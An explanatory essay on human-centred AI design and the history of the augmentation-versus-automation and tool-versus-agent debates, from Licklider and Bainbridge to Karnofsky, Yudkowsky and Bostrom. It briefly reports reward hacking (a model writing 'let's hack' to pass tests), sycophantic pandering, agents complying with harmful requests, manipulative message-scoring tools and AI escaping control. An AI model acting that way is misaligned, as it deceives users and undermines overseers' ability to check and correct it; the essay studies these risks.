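# Human-centred AI design: which kinds of AI to build, and whether some architectures are preferable

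## What a developer can choose, and the argument for choosing

Human-centred AI design is the practice of building artificial intelligence around human needs, abilities and control. People in the field disagree about exactly what the phrase covers, but they agree that AI comes in many kinds and that developers decide which kind to make. A developer can build a system for one task or for thousands, and can design it either to give a person an answer or to act on the answer itself.

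In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, asked in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, "what kind of AI does the world really want?" He was thinking mainly of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and favoured versions with limited scope and limited freedom to act. His question applies equally to ordinary software.

Suleyman's question differs from the one AI safety researchers usually ask, which takes a system as given and is about how to contain it (keep it secure and under control) or align it (get it to behave as people intend). Suppose a small firm wants help with its bookkeeping. A safety engineer might ask how to stop an AI with access to the firm's bank account from making a ruinous payment. Someone asking Suleyman's question would first ask why the AI needs access to the account at all, when a program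 that flags odd invoices might be enough.

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a system was built right, from validation, which means checking that it was the right system to build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses both terms. The two overlap, since picking a more limited system is often a way of making it safer. But a homework program might never malfunction and still be the wrong thing to build, if pupils who use it stop learning.

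### Six choices

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, or that people can adapt it to do. A chatbot that can discuss routes, history and cooking is more general than a phone's route planner, which only finds routes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) reserve "narrow AI" for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Generality is a matter of degree, so similar systems can reasonably be classified differently. Casper and colleagues use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as their example of a system without generality, citing the 2021 version. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to other jobs, like predicting where a small molecule will bind.

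Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, lies near the far end of that scale. Casper and colleagues add that AGI must be highly autonomous, whereas Bengio and colleagues define it by performance alone. A machine that could answer any question as well as an expert, but never acted on its own, would meet only the second definition.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each step. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of it, though it can only mow lawns. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how able the system is, because even a very able system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools a system can use. A program that can only call a calculator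 has high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching, while one that can browse the web, run code and write documents has low autonomy if it keeps stopping for feedback.

Capability is how well a system does its tasks. More capability is not always useful. Casper and colleagues point out that people often ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries or ideas, which a weaker model handles well. Capability is also easy to confuse with autonomy, partly because researchers tend to measure both with the same tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark shows that an agent can finish a task, but not how often it would stop and ask.

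Architecture is how a system is put together. A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, that developers train to predict text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model is only one part of what people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

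A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that calls it, gives it tools and controls what happens to its output. A developer can use a scaffold to turn a language model into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal. The scaffold passes the goal to the model, and the model writes a next step, such as "open this file". The scaffold then carries out the step and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the work is done or somebody stops it.

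A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. People can read this reasoning, which makes it attractive for oversight, but Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Singapore Consensus* that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

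The training objective is what the training process rewards. Predicting text is one objective. Another comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people who say which answer they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The behaviour developers reward can differ from the behaviour they want. Casper and colleagues note that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions, which they link to mental health crises among users. They also describe a model that wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. Both behaviours resulted from the choice of objective, although nobody asked for them.

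The last choice is what role to leave to the person. A developer can aim at augmentation, using a machine to extend what a person can do, or at automation, using it to do the task in the person's place. Many arrangements lie between the two, and Feng and colleagues sketch five of them, all with the same model, tools and request. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

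As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, leaves the reading to the agent, does the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions and can pause it or ask for changes, but cannot take control or freely edit the work. An approver mostly signs off on steps, and an observer watches. These sketches show what a developer could build, but they don't test which arrangement serves people best. The answer may depend on the setting. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on trust and reliance in which no single arrangement suited every setting.

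### Five systems side by side

The table places five familiar systems on these dimensions. The entries describe typical versions, and a developer could change many of them.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Capability | Architecture | Objective | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Narrow | Low | Better than most people at finding fast routes | Search over a map, with traffic data | Short travel time | Picks a route and drives |
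| AlphaFold | Narrow, though AlphaFold 3 is broader | Low | Far beyond unaided people at predicting protein shapes | Specialised neural network | Match known structures | Chooses the protein, uses the prediction |
| Self-driving car | Narrow: driving | High | Fewer crashes than human drivers in published comparisons | Sensors, neural networks, planning software | Safe, lawful, prompt trips | Names the destination |
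| Chatbot | General | Low | High in many subjects, uneven | Language model with a chat interface | Predict text, then give answers people prefer | Asks, checks, acts |
| Coding agent | Broad, with software at the centre | Medium to high, depending on permissions | High at programming | Language model in a scaffold with tools | Predict text, then pass tests | Sets the task, reviews the result |

How general an AI system is doesn't determine whether it acts on its own, though people often talk as if narrow systems were passive and general ones were agents. A self-driving car does only one kind of thing but does it without a human driver, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but has no effect on the world until a person acts on what it wrote.

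*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores AI systems for autonomy and generality on scales from 0 to 5. Cars from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, got a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, got a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, got a 3 for autonomy despite scoring 1 for generality. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and the systems are old, but it's hard to see how any sensible scoring would rate the chatbot as more autonomous than the car.

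The same paper stresses that a profile can change without a new model. If a developer gives a chatbot's language model a browser and a command line, it moves towards the bottom row of the table.

### Benefit and control

There are two grounds for preferring one kind of AI to another, human benefit and human control. A system benefits people if they end up better off: healthier, safer, more skilled or better paid. People control it if they can direct, correct and stop it. The two grounds often favour the same system, since one that nobody can correct will sooner or later harm somebody. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel identify a standing tension between them. Autonomy is valuable because it saves people effort, and a system can only have more of it if people direct and oversee it less.

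Self-driving cars are an example of this conflict. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as Loupia (2026) reported in September in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The institute's comparison calls for some caution because crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*.

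A passenger in such a car cannot correct a bad lane change. A steering wheel and the right to use it would restore that control, but if the figures hold and passengers drove like the average person, more of them would crash. The driverless design therefore benefits passengers more but gives them less control.

Control by people other than the passenger matters too. Waymo's staff monitor the cars remotely, and public authorities can take a fleet off the road. Casper and colleagues judge that even a car that drove better than every human would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because driving is all it can do. So an argument that appeals to control has to specify who has it, and whether it is control over a trip, a fleet, or AI as a whole.

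### Four premises

The argument that developers should choose among kinds of AI on these grounds rests on four premises. Any one of them could be false while the others are true, and different evidence would count against each.

1. Different kinds of AI are possible. Developers must be able to set generality, autonomy and capability at least partly apart, and keep them where they set them. The five systems in the table suffice for today's technology at a moderate level of ability. The evidence to look for on the other side would be signs that the properties come as a bundle, for instance if nobody could build a system that was excellent at science without also making it general and inclined to pursue goals. Another bad sign would be limits that never last. If users routinely turned every chatbot into an agent by adding a scaffold, the choice would no longer be the developer's.

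2. The kinds differ in benefit or control. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change the kind of system and hold the rest fixed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models were as chatbots. Against the premise would count careful comparisons that found no such gaps: people learning as much, earning as much and catching as many errors whichever kind they used. So would a finding that the gaps came from how much care developers took, and vanished when they took equal care.

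3. The preferred kind works well enough. It need not win at everything, since a route planner is no worse for being unable to write poetry, but it has to do the job people want done. Head-to-head tests in which it lost badly on important work would count against this premise, and so would restrictions that fail in use. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". One such method, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The best tamper-resistant versions hold out for only several hundred steps of further training by someone who wants the knowledge back.

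4. Choosing the preferred kind can survive competition. Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem here, because less safe models of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. If companies that limited their systems kept losing customers, investors and staff to companies that did not, or quietly dropped the limits to keep up, that would count heavily against the premise. There is some pressure the other way, since doubts about the reliability and security of agents hold back their adoption, in the view of Casper and colleagues, and a buyer with such doubts may pay for control. Were this premise alone to fail, the preferred kind of AI would be no less preferable. But a single developer could do little about it, and the choice would pass to governments, or to companies acting together.

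## Extending people or replacing them, 1960 to 1999

The oldest question in this debate is whether computers should extend human thought or take it over. Researchers already disagreed about this by 1960, although few people had used a computer directly.

### Computers as partners in thought

In the spring and summer of 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during his working hours. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking, like those that factories made of manual work, and found none. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) reports that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise comparable,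 because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

Licklider inferred that machines could do most of this work better than people. He also noticed that he often chose problems by whether the clerical work was manageable rather than by whether he could solve them. He was his own only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate and that for a while he mainly kept records. The 85 per cent figure is therefore anecdotal, but his argument depends only on a good part of intellectual work being routine, which is hard to doubt.

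Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, find information and draw the graphs. The computers of the time could only solve problems that somebody had fully specified beforehand. Licklider wanted help earlier, while a person was still working out what to ask, and that required quick exchanges between person and computer. To illustrate the delay, he imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over.

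Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who went on to invent the computer mouse, proposed a broader version of the idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system, and asked how to improve the whole. By "augmenting" he meant making people better able to approach a complex situation, understand it and solve its problems. His condensed version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), counts both faster and better understanding as gains. On this view, a new notation or a better way of organising notes can augment people as much as a faster machine can.

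Other researchers wanted a machine that could think for itself. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the General Problem Solver, and another program proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as high-school students in Brooklyn, with similar mistakes. Such programs succeed if they solve the problem alone, whereas augmentation succeeds if the person does better with the machine than without it, even if the machine could solve nothing by itself.

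Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually, and he cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves from about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His case for augmentation rested on what machines could not yet do, so it gives no reason to keep people in the work once machines can do it alone.

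Augmentation still has advocates. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, trace it to the study of human-computer interaction and complain that it remains a minority position. They argue that the dominant view in Silicon Valley is that AI is almost entirely about automating human labour.

### Tasks to keep from computers

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation. He was disturbed by how much people read into it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that, however intelligent machines become, there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). His examples included legal cases, psychotherapy and planning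 battles, according to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*.

The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write down, whereas choosing takes judgement, including emotion and other things that nobody can put into numbers, as Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford who reviewed the book, reconstructed the argument in three steps in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976):

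1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had read the book as claiming that computers will never be very clever, and the second step can sound that way. Weizenbaum's argument was that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns from a different experience of the world than a human being does.

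Weizenbaum took machine psychotherapy as his test case. He reported that McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He wrote that a surgeon has to treat a patient as an object while cutting, but that the patient must never be led to see himself as one. He feared that therapy from a computer would lead patients to see themselves that way, and that the resulting idea of what a human being is would damage the whole culture.

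Buchanan first disputed the opening step of the argument, saying that we sometimes want to treat someone as less than a whole person, as when a polling station counts votes without asking who cast them. If so, a computer's failure to understand people fully does not show that using it for a given task would be wrong. He also thought Weizenbaum's practical advice was far too sweeping. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, but Buchanan pointed out that almost any interesting work on energy, transport or communication would have unforeseeable ones.

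Weizenbaum also worried that managers and doctors would stop feeling responsible for decisions once a program made them. Buchanan took this seriously but considered it a design problem. In his view, a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if the person in charge is able and willing to overrule it.

That seems a good answer about responsibility, and it anticipates much of the later work on readable systems. It does not answer the objection to machine therapy, since a program could explain every step and still leave a patient feeling like an object. Whether patients would feel that way is an empirical question, and in his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum expressed the fear that they would but gave no evidence.

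### The trouble with automating most of a job

In the 1970s, divers were reaching the depth limit for safe work, and nobody knew how to build an undersea robot that could operate on its own. The obvious compromise was a remote-controlled vehicle with a human operator and some help from a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation for such systems.

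At the lowest level, the operator works out what to do and the computer carries it out. At slightly higher levels, the computer lists the options, then recommends one. In the middle of the scale, it acts if the operator approves, or acts unless the operator stops it in time. Higher still, it acts and then reports what it did, and at level ten it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Feng and colleagues describe five user roles for today's agents, from operator to observer, that cover the same range.

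An experimental robot arm at MIT from the same period combined automatic operation with human control. The operator pressed a series of buttons to record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and turned again. The operator could stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

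The scale made it easier to see that automation comes in degrees, but it gave designers no rule for choosing a level. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, showed why it can go wrong to automate as much as the technology allows and leave a person to handle the rest.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set that is likely to include the hardest. The operator now has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

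Taking manual control of a plant requires skill. Experienced operators change its output in a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and make it swing around the target. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people only acquire it properly by controlling the plant and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never have had.

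The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. The job also calls for more skill than usual then, because something has already gone wrong.

Monitoring an automated plant is also difficult. Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty arises when a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person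 can. No person can then check its decisions as it makes them, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's paper counts against a simple reading of Licklider, who wanted people to handle the rare events that no program covered. She argued that it was no longer enough to give people and machines the tasks each does best, because that ignores how people maintain the skills their tasks require. However, Licklider's scientist works on the problem all day, so their knowledge stays fresh. Licklider had also criticised systems whose operators do only what engineers failed to automate, and he refused to call such systems symbiotic.

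Some of her remedies are cheap, such as letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Where that is too risky, they need practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems almost never need a human to step in, so they may require the most spending on training. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of quietly compensating until the trouble is out of control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She thought a plant should not exist if it can fail within seconds, nobody can build a reliable automatic response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

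Bainbridge reviewed existing research rather than running an experiment, and some of that research favoured automation. One study found that people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument is strongest against automation that does nearly everything but still relies on a person to step in when it fails. A driverless taxi that never needs its passenger to take over avoids much of the problem, at least for the passenger. In the 2020s, researchers have run experiments to test whether people who use AI lose skills in the same way.

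### Control or delegation

By the 1990s people were also asking this question about office software and the web. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated it at two conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

Shneiderman, who later developed a framework for human-centred AI, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In such an interface, users see the objects they are working on, select them by pointing, get feedback within a tenth of a second, and can undo their actions. He showed a program that plots about 1,500 films as coloured dots by year and popularity. The user drags sliders to remove films that are too long or too old, until only a few are left.

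He also showed a chart that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. Some odd lines appeared, and his team first suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that police had brought in all these young people for drug possession on the same day in the same county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern of this kind, which people can see in a moment.

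His best point was that people can take responsibility for a program's results if they can see what it is doing and predict what it will do next. He argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents makes the computer seem to blame for failures, although the cause is always a programmer or an operator.

Maes wanted software that learns a user's habits and acts without waiting for instructions. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before lowering the price. She argued that the web was too large, messy and changeable for anyone to draw a useful picture of it, and that people with too much to keep track of eventually have to delegate.

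She also argued that good controls are no use to someone who doesn't want to do the job. She said that even if her car had perfect controls for repairing the engine, she would leave the work to somebody else. This argument is hard to answer, because control takes time and attention, and people reasonably choose where to spend them.

She accepted that agents might leave people ignorant, as critics such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had warned. She argued that she would never learn about cars, but she could call a mechanic and learn about something else. Her argument depends on there still being skilled mechanics to call. In Bainbridge's plant, the operator is the expert others would call, and the operator's own skill fades.

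Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand them and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, provided the user could still predict what it would do. Maes thought they had been looking at different problems, since Shneiderman worked with trained professionals and orderly databases, while she worked with ordinary people on the web. She had also chosen tasks where a mistake, such as a bad suggestion for a web page, would do little harm, because she expected agents that are always right to be very hard to make.

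Neither Shneiderman nor Maes presented a controlled comparison of the two approaches, though Shneiderman called for more tests of real users on real tasks. There was one accidental test during the debate, when a colleague borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. Nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague did not know that the camera focuses on whatever is in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers.

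### A rule for acting unasked

If an agent can be useful but sometimes guesses wrong, a designer needs to know when it should act. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out an answer in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test program, LookOut, learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When the user opened an email, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

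The rule comes from decision theory. The designer gives each possible outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. The program multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Horvitz states the rule in symbols, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
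|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Suppose for now that the program cannot ask the user, and let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Doing nothing has an expected utility of p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal when 1.6p = 1, or p = 0.625, so the program should act only if it estimates that the user is more than 62.5 per cent likely to want the action.

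The threshold is above 50 per cent because acting wrongly costs 1 compared with doing nothing, while missing a chance to help costs only 0.6. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting wrongly divided by the sum of the two costs, here 1/1.6, or about 0.63. For a user in a hurry, a missed chance might cost 0.9, which lowers the threshold to about 0.53. The threshold also falls on a large screen, where an unwanted calendar window gets in the way less, and rises when the user is deep in other work and the interruption is worse. If a wrong action were a hundred times as costly as a missed chance, the program would have to be about 99 per cent sure.

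Asking is usually a compromise, less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than doing what the user wanted. With the values in the table, its expected utility is 0.7 + 0.2p, so the program should do nothing when p is below 37.5 per cent, ask when it is between 37.5 and 87.5 per cent, and act when it is above 87.5 per cent. At the old threshold of 62.5 per cent, asking has an expected utility of 0.825, compared with 0.625 for acting or doing nothing.

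Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Limiting the disruption makes more automation acceptable even if the program's guesses are no more accurate. The design also meets some of Shneiderman's demands, because the user can correct the result or start the service by hand.

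The rule depends on the probabilities and utilities it is given. A program that estimates 90 per cent when the true figure is 60 will act when it ought to ask. The utilities are a matter of judgement. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. The calculation also treats each occasion separately. Bainbridge's operators lose their skill over months, even though each decision to let the machine act may have been right, and Horvitz's calculation doesn't include that loss in any of its outcomes.

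## Tools or agents, 2012 to 2016

Shneiderman and Maes's earlier debate was about software that charted films and sold second-hand CDs. In 2012 people began arguing about whether a machine far more intelligent than any human should show its results to a user or act on them itself.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the argument with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). It explained why he would not recommend the institute, a small research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The charity expected somebody to build an AGI that would reshape the world to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. It wanted to work out a "Friendly" function in advance, one whose results people could accept. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent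 and experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could test it before the fate of the world depended on it. He thought people could build a safer kind of machine.

### From Google Maps to AGI

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into two short programs with the same first step:

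1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D.
2. A tool then displays A, its likely consequences and the other good options. An agent carries out A.

The tool's instructions don't include making P large in the world. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything, and saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. It could still make ordinary mistakes, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking a bad option first.

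He had several reasons for thinking that an AGI could work this way. He thought practically all existing software could. IBM's quiz program Watson answered aloud on television, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses with a score for each. Software also kept overtaking people in new domains while remaining a tool. Finally, he suspected, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If programmers can find the point where the scoring ends, they can leave out the code that acts.

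Some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, would not allow Karnofsky's plan. But nobody could write a Friendly utility function into such a copy either, so he thought his plan could be used in almost every case where the institute's could.

He also answered some objections. If a tool needed more data, it could list what to collect and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. If it had to improve its own code, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. To the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power quickly, he replied that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, and that the remedy was security. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it leaves open whether careful developers who build tools can keep up with careless ones who build agents.

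### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, conceded that a machine that only plans might turn out to be the right thing to build. But he denied that it was the obvious choice or that it avoided the hard problems.

He disputed Karnofsky's evidence from existing software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking permission, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People mostly notice the software that makes suggestions because the rest runs out of sight. This seems right, and it weakens Karnofsky's claim that tools are the natural default, though not his claim that programmers could build them.

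Yudkowsky's main complaint was that "tool" was too vague. He wrote that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else was "just more English". Karnofsky had sketched a program that looped over all possible actions, predicted and scored the outcome of each, and reported the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky identified four parts that nobody knew how to build: those that would understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the result.

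The part that finds plans worried him because it involves a lot of work that is easy to overlook. Even a route planner does not try every route, and some faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. In a general planner, the shortcuts used to narrow the search would determine which plans were scored at all, so the answer would depend on them as well as on what the user wanted. The shortcuts would also have to be very clever. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that did better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs before it displayed anything.

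The person who is supposed to check the plan may not be able to. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. A biologist today could check it with AlphaFold, but would then be trusting another program.

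If the designer therefore requires plans that users understand, the program has to select its wording by the effect on the user. Yudkowsky thought this created new problems, and he borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program outputs a prediction that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide in despair. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost, as the patient requested.

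In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He proposed having it print its best policy instead of following it. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and carry the policy out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has no readable policy to print. It predicts its own sensory inputs by combining a vast number of programs, and nobody knows what any of them represents.

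He added that even "what will be the effect?" is a hard question. For example, two plans might both get a grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Every plan has countless effects, so a program that lacks the information that people value music may leave the loss of the collection out of its answer.

Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had dealt with both difficulties. Nobody could make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, yet its map shows people what they need. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a guide. He preferred the example of the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. That program blended 107 algorithms and could hardly explain any of its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that the winning team had good ways of seeing why it made them, but neither he nor Yudkowsky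 checked.

### Which objections apply to every design

Some of Yudkowsky's points hold for any system that answers questions. If its answers are better than people's own, people will sometimes be unable to check them, although they can when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. Any summary leaves things out, so something has to determine which effects are worth mentioning. People act on answers, so a bad answer can do harm even if the program has no goals.

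The risk of manipulation depends on how the program scores its possible outputs. In *Superintelligence 16* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on AI risk, gave the example of a tool asked for a way to make paperclips. It could search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if the user followed it, or for the message that would lead to the most paperclips once the user had read it, which could be a manipulative one.

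In an invented example, plan A would make 1,000 paperclips but sounds so alarming that the user has only a 5 per cent chance of accepting it. Plan B would make 600 and has a 90 per cent chance. A program that scores plans gives A 1,000 and B 600, so it displays A, which the user will probably reject. A program that scores messages gives A 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and B 0.9 × 600 = 540, so it displays B. The message-scoring program would also favour any wording that hid what was alarming about A. Grace noted that the user of a plan-scoring tool might still overlook something terrible in the plan, but the tool would not have designed the plan to hide it.

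The story of the patient also works only if the program scores its answers by what happens after the patient reads them. Karnofsky had specified a fixed display method not driven by a utility function, which would rule this out. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write such a method for a superhuman planner, and suspected that communicating intelligibly with people always requires some reasoning about how they will react. He may be right that it is hard, but that is an engineering claim researchers can test. Scientist AI, a later project, is an attempt to build a predictor with no goals of its own.

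### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the debate within a wider classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which divided very capable AI into four types. Grace summarised them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) and its sequel. The table shows what control people would keep over each type.

| Type | What it does | Control that people keep | Main worry |
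|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | They can isolate it, limit its goals and check some answers | The operator may misuse it, or believe a harmful answer |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits | They choose each command, and may see a preview | It may follow the words and miss the intention |
| Sovereign | Pursues long-range aims without waiting for orders | They set its aims, and may see a preview first | Nobody approves the later steps |
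| Tool | Works as software that nobody designed to pursue goals | They decide what to do with its output | It may come to act like an agent anyway |

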